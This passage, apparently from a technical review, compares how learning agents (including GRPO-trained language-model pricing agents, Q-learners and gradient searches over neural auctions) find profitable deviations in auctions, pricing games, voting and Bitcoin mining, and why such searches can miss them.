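3. Let both versions continue. Because they share random seeds, differences between them come from the forced deviation.
4. Compare the rival's next price, and the deviating firm's profit over several rounds, across the two versions.

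Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and in the copy one of them is forced down to 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut, so its reply per unit of the cut is 1. For a firm that only maximises current profit, the reply to a 10% cut would be about 0.4 per unit. Tran and Yu say that agents enforce high prices if the reply is larger than this and the cut loses money.

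When nobody deviated, the shared seeds made the two versions give the same answer in 94–98% of calls to models that the researchers ran themselves, but in only 23–45% of calls through OpenAI's service. The mismatches added noise to the results for OpenAI's models but did not bias them. The researchers also checked that the audit caught agents they had told to punish. As another check, they multiplied all prices by ten, which should not change a strategic agent's index.

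In the next table, each agent plays a copy of itself. The rows for trained models show the first training run of each kind.

| Pricing agent | Price index | Reply per unit of the cut | Does deviating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a price-copier | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
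| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| Q-learner | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| GPT-5.2, untrained | 1.23 | 1.01 | No clear effect |

GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine untrained pricing models that punished price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the equilibrium level. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, so stated intentions again did not match behaviour.

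### What the trained models learned

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model on the mechanism itself. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a Qwen model first imitated example negotiations and then practised against GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent. Tran and Yu used the same training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program plays a group of games from the same starting point, eight in both studies, and gives each action the credit

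credit = reward that followed the action − average reward in the group

It then makes actions with positive credit more likely. In the pricing game, the reward included later profits, so an agent could in principle learn that punishing a rival is profitable.

Qwen3-0.6B learned different pricing strategies depending on the rival it trained against. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge about half a unit above cost, whatever the other firm charged. Against a rival that copied the agent's last price, it learned to keep prices high, because the rival copied every cut and so reduced the agent's later profit. Against a rival that regularly undercut the high price, it learned to match each cut.

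Two copies of the agent trained against the price-copier each charged 2, twice their cost, and earned 1.50 times the equilibrium profit. Two copies of the agent trained against the cheater charged the same price and earned 1.49 times the equilibrium profit. Despite these similar results, the audit found that the pairs responded differently to a 10% price cut. In the first pair, neither firm reacted to the other's cut, which gained the deviator 0.39 of one round's equilibrium profit. Each agent had learned to avoid a punishment that the other would never carry out. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut, and the deviator lost 0.18 of one round's equilibrium profit.

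Only four of the nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that enforced high prices. Even in those four, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable. An audit that forced only the 10% cut would have missed these profitable deviations.

In the trading game, following a fixed rule can look like collusion. Two traders learn an asset's value v and place orders, and larger orders move the price against both of them. In one version of the market, each trader would order 1.41v in equilibrium and 1.06v in a cartel. Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly v, which earned about as much as a cartel. But it ordered the same amount with no rival present, and it did not react to forced deviations. With half as much random trading by others, the equilibrium order would be 0.71v, and the same rule would look extremely competitive. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, traded close to the equilibrium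 without any training.

### Strategies the models never tried

Starting a price war early in a game would have earned the agent about one round's equilibrium profit more than matching the cheater's price cut. In a price war, the agent charges at least 0.1 less than both the equilibrium price and the cheater's price, which stops the cheating for ten rounds. No language model learned to do this without help, because training can reward only what the model tries, and the models rarely tried a price war. In each of the nine runs, the model tried one between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. Even at the highest of these rates, a group of eight answers has less than a 0.5% chance of including a price war. If all eight answers are the same and earn the same, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

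Matching the rival's price was much easier to discover than the price war. The rival's last price appears in the prompt, and the model often copied numbers from the prompt, whereas the war needed a price that did not appear there. PPO, which can learn even when all the answers in a group agree, also failed to find the war. Q-learners, which try every price, found it in 49 of 50 runs when given about 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 when given the same amount.

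Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war, and updated the model as if it had chosen the price war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars, doing so in 30–58% of the responses it chose itself. It did not learn this when the update excluded the forced price wars. A tester who suspects a particular deviation could force it in the same way, much as You and colleagues started their searches of neural auctions from promising misreports.

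The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Larger ones might learn more, but without training, models with up to 32 billion parameters chose a price war in at most 1.5% of their answers. In three of the four runs, the trained model started a price war only in situations like those in which the researchers had forced one, such as after a cut from the joint-profit price of about 1.92. When two copies had settled at a price of 2, they answered a 10% cut by matching it once, which made the cut profitable again.

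## When the learned agents came close to a best response

Some learned agents found nearly all of the gain available from deviating, while others found almost none. The table compares the main experiments. Where the benchmark is only a stronger search, the share of the gain that the agent found is an upper bound, because the search may also have missed some of the gain. Where all the agents were learning, the last column shows how much more an agent could have gained by switching to a best response.

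| Experiment and deviator | What the agent knows | Opponents | Choices | Method | Benchmark | Share of the best gain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*: bidder, 2 items | Auction network, rivals' bids | Fixed | 2 bids | Gradient search | Exact integer program | 53–84% |
| You and colleagues: bidder in ALGnet, 2 items | Same | Fixed | 2 bids | Gradient search | Exhaustive search | 96–99% |
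| Same, 10 items, 3 or 5 bidders | Same | Fixed | 10 bids | Gradient search | Stronger search | At most 33% with 3 bidders, 47% with 5 |
| Same, RegretFormer with a regret budget of 0.1% | Same | Fixed | 2 or 10 bids | Gradient search | Stronger search | At most 71% with 1 bidder and 2 items, 2.7% with 2 bidders and 2 items, 1.4% with 3 bidders and 10 items |
| Same, RegretNet, 10 items, 3 or 5 bidders | Same | Fixed | 10 bids | Gradient search | Stronger search | All that is known with 3 bidders, at most 90% with 5 |
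| Nedelec and colleagues (2019): repeated bidder | Seller's rule, distribution of rivals' bids | Fixed rivals, seller adapts | A bid for every value | Gradient search, smoothed objective | Closed form | Lazy 91%, Myerson 98%, eager at most 68% |
| Nedelec and colleagues (2021): repeated bidder | Own profit | Fixed rivals, seller retrains | 1 or 3 parameters | Policy gradient | Closed form | 51% or 59% |
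| Holliday and colleagues: one voter | Own values, one poll | Fixed | 6–720 ballots | Supervised learning | Exhaustive search with full information | 30–40% for Instant Runoff with only the winner known, below 0 in some other cases |
| Hou and colleagues: one Bitcoin miner | Public chain, own hidden blocks | Fixed | 4 actions a step | Deep Q-learning | Exact solver | About 94% for a miner with 40% of the power |
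| Same, three miners | Same | Learning | 4 actions a step | PPO | None | No gain found |
| d'Eon and colleagues: two bidders | Own type, prices, total demand | Learning | Up to 10 bundles a round | MCCFR, PPO | Exhaustive search | Nothing left in 904 of 1,000 runs |
| Same, three bidders | Same | Learning | Up to 12 bundles a round | MCCFR, PPO | Exhaustive search where feasible | MCCFR: at most 0.03 left; PPO: usually over 3 |
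| Thoma and colleagues: one bidder | Own value, past prices | Fixed | 1 bid a round | Soft actor-critic | Closed form | 98–99% |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz: two first-price bidders | Own profit | Learning | 19 bids | Q-learning | Closed form | 0.30 left for each when both bid 0.30 |
| Tran and Yu: one seller | Past prices | Fixed | Any price | GRPO | A known better strategy | Missed in all 9 runs |

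### What gradient search needs

The number of bids to choose mattered less than one might expect. RegretFormer's own test missed almost all of the gain with two bidders and two items, while RegretNet's test found as much with three bidders and ten items as the later guided search did. More items still call for a longer search. ALGnet's test found nearly the whole gain with two items but only a third of it with three bidders and ten items. In that larger setting, increasing the search from 300 steps to 2,000 brought the result to 98% of the best known figure.

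Extra items are a much bigger obstacle for a program that only samples misreports. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* includes a version of RegretNet that trains against the best of a sample of misreports, without taking gradient steps to improve them. With one bidder and two items, it earned 0.557 with a measured regret below 0.001. A random report falls within 0.1 of a given target on every item about 4% of the time when there are two items, but only about once in ten million tries when there are ten.

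The number of starting points probably explains some of the difference between the first two rows of the table. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* used a single search of 1,000 steps from the honest bid, although the best misreport was often far away. ALGnet's test used 300 random starting points. The comparison is imperfect because the exact calculation required a different kind of allocation layer, one that can set a bidder's chance of winning to exactly zero, which may have created flat regions where the search had no slope to follow. More starting points and steps don't guarantee success. With RegretNet's settings, which required the most computation, the search found only 3% of the known gain in RegretFormer because the learning rate was too high.

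With a smoothed objective, the search could find bids that lower reserve prices, but in the eager auction the network still earned less than the thresholding formula that Nedelec and colleagues had published in 2018. A smooth objective gives the search a slope to follow, but the slope may lead to a poor local optimum. Methods that compare actions directly don't need a slope. One of them, MCCFR, reached exact equilibria in clock auctions, where a bidder's payoff jumps whenever it gains or loses a licence.

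### Inputs and targets in supervised learning

The strategic voters needed a useful poll to gain from misreporting their preferences, and head-to-head results generally helped them more than first-place counts. But under Minimax in the spatial model, even networks given every head-to-head margin gained nothing by misreporting.

How a network processes its inputs can matter as much as what the inputs contain. d'Eon and colleagues tried two network designs for their PPO bidders. The first, a plain network, had to learn separately how to evaluate each bundle of licences, while the second applied the same calculation to every bundle. Eight of the ten best configurations used the second design.

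A supervised network can also learn its target well and still lose utility, because the ballot that is most often best may do a lot of harm when it is wrong. Holliday and colleagues tried two alternatives to their original training target. One counted every profitable ballot as correct, not just the best, and the other used a different loss function. Neither changed the results much, but both left out how much utility a bad ballot would lose, so the target may still explain why some networks did worse than honest voters.

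Their stopping rule may also have missed small gains. Training ended after ten checks in a row without an improvement of at least 0.001 in average profitability. Suppose a voter can gain 0.2 in one election out of 200. Perfect play would be worth 0.001 on average, and a network that had learned to exploit half of these opportunities would gain 0.0005, which the rule would count as no improvement.

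### Rewards and untried actions

A reinforcement learning agent has to detect a gain amid random variation in its rewards. This is difficult for a miner just above the threshold where deviating becomes profitable, and rare rewards make it harder. Suppose one block in 100 carries a fee worth ten ordinary block rewards. These fees add 0.1 block rewards to the average income per block, but measuring that average with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 blocks. Li and colleagues note that WeRLman, which trained on such fees, used variance reduction to limit the noise.

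A weak signal does little harm when the choices it guides hardly affect profit. In the auction of two items in turn, Thoma and colleagues' agent typically missed the optimal bid by about 0.05 in the first round and 0.03 in the second, but its profit was only 0.0016 below the optimum.

Delayed rewards caused more trouble for Hou and colleagues. PPO did poorly with its default settings after they put four turns between blocks. They raised the weight on future rewards from 0.99 to 0.997 per turn, which extended the agent's effective horizon from about 25 blocks to 83. They also introduced the extra turns gradually and started some episodes from positions reached by a known selfish strategy. That last technique requires a known attack, which a tester with a new mechanism may not have.

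An agent also can't learn the value of an action it never tries. Tran and Yu's models learned to start price wars only after the researchers had forced some during training. Designers can accidentally rule out good actions too, for example by letting simulated bidders bid only on bundles they want. D'Eon and colleagues cite auctions in which such bidding is never optimal in equilibrium.

Agents that try every action don't always come close to a best response. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, low bids persisted in a longer run than their main experiment, with constant exploration, where each agent made about 100,000 random bids, or more than 5,000 at each price. Too little exploration may therefore not be the reason for the low bids in the main experiment, where each agent made only about 125 random bids in a million auctions, apart from an early phase in which high initial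 estimates encouraged it to try everything.

### Fixed and learning opponents

Those Q-learners are good at finding a best response to a rival that doesn't change. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite a proof that a single Q-learner finds the optimal policy in a stable environment, and note that this isn't guaranteed when several learn at once. *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* proves a similar result for a policy gradient bidder, but only for the seller's current rule. The policy gradient bidder of Nedelec and colleagues reached at most 59% of the best gain when the seller kept retraining, although its restricted strategies and constant experimenting also limited its gain.

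An agent trained against a fixed opponent can still miss the best response. Tran and Yu's models trained against a cheater with a fixed strategy and missed a more profitable reply. Exploiting a fixed opponent also doesn't show that a response is close to the best one. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent that learned to exploit AlphaZero, a strong game-playing program, in a game too large for the best response to be computed exactly. Their result proves that AlphaZero has a weakness but doesn't establish how large it is.

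Agents that learn together can also end up playing best responses to one another, as they did in most of the two-bidder clock auctions. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports that deep reinforcement learning agents found equilibria by playing against themselves in sequential auctions and elimination contests. A separate program checks the results, and its error shrinks with a finer grid and larger samples, provided that bids don't change abruptly with values.

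Training does not ensure that an agent comes close to a best response, because each agent adjusts to what its rivals did during training, and those rivals may since have changed. A tester who wants to know how much an agent could gain by deviating should therefore freeze the other agents and train a new one against them.

### Why a search may find nothing

When a search finds no profitable deviation, there may be none, the agent may have lacked the information to profit from one, or the search may have failed. The agent's own results look the same in all three cases.

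To show that no deviation exists, a tester needs a proof or an exhaustive check. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* provides one for learned auctions of a single item. There, suitable payments can make honesty optimal as long as a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. The researchers therefore discarded the payment network after training and used integer programming to check the allocation network for this property. All the RegretNet auctions they report passed. The exhaustive searches of clock auctions are also conclusive, but only for the simplified auctions in the simulation.

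To find out whether an agent lacked information, a tester can calculate the best strategy for someone who knows only what the agent knows. Holliday and colleagues point out that this is feasible when a voter knows only the order of the candidates by first-place votes. A program would generate many random elections, keep those that match the poll, and find the ballot with the highest average payoff across them. The difference between this payoff and a fully informed manipulator's would be the loss from missing information, and any further shortfall would be the network's failure to learn. They did not use this method in their experiments, so their results for Instant Runoff do not separate the two causes. A full table of margins has too many possible values for this kind of sampling. But under six of the eight methods the table contains everything a manipulator needs, so any shortfall there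 is a failure to learn.

A failed search is easiest to recognise when another method finds a larger gain. For ALGnet with ten items, changing a single bid gained more than the network's own test had found. Without another method, the tester can check whether the agent finds a known profitable deviation, preferably in a mechanism of the same size, because PPO passed such a test in the two-bidder clock auctions and then failed badly with three bidders.

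A truthful auction can test for the opposite error, where the agent reports gains that don't exist. Thoma and colleagues' agent passed this test in the second-price auction, but they averaged over only 4,000 simulated auctions. The resulting standard error of about 0.004 is too large to detect a false gain of 0.001.

It is unclear whether the three strategic miners that settled on honest mining had missed a profitable deviation. Hou and colleagues had compared their system with an exact solver only for a single miner, using deep Q-learning and a simpler simulator. In the new simulator, a PPO miner found a profitable strategy against one honest and one selfish miner, so the training could discover some deviations. But that doesn't show that it would have found one when all three miners were learning. Because all three ended up mining honestly, a tester could keep two of them mining honestly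 and calculate the third's best response with an exact solver.
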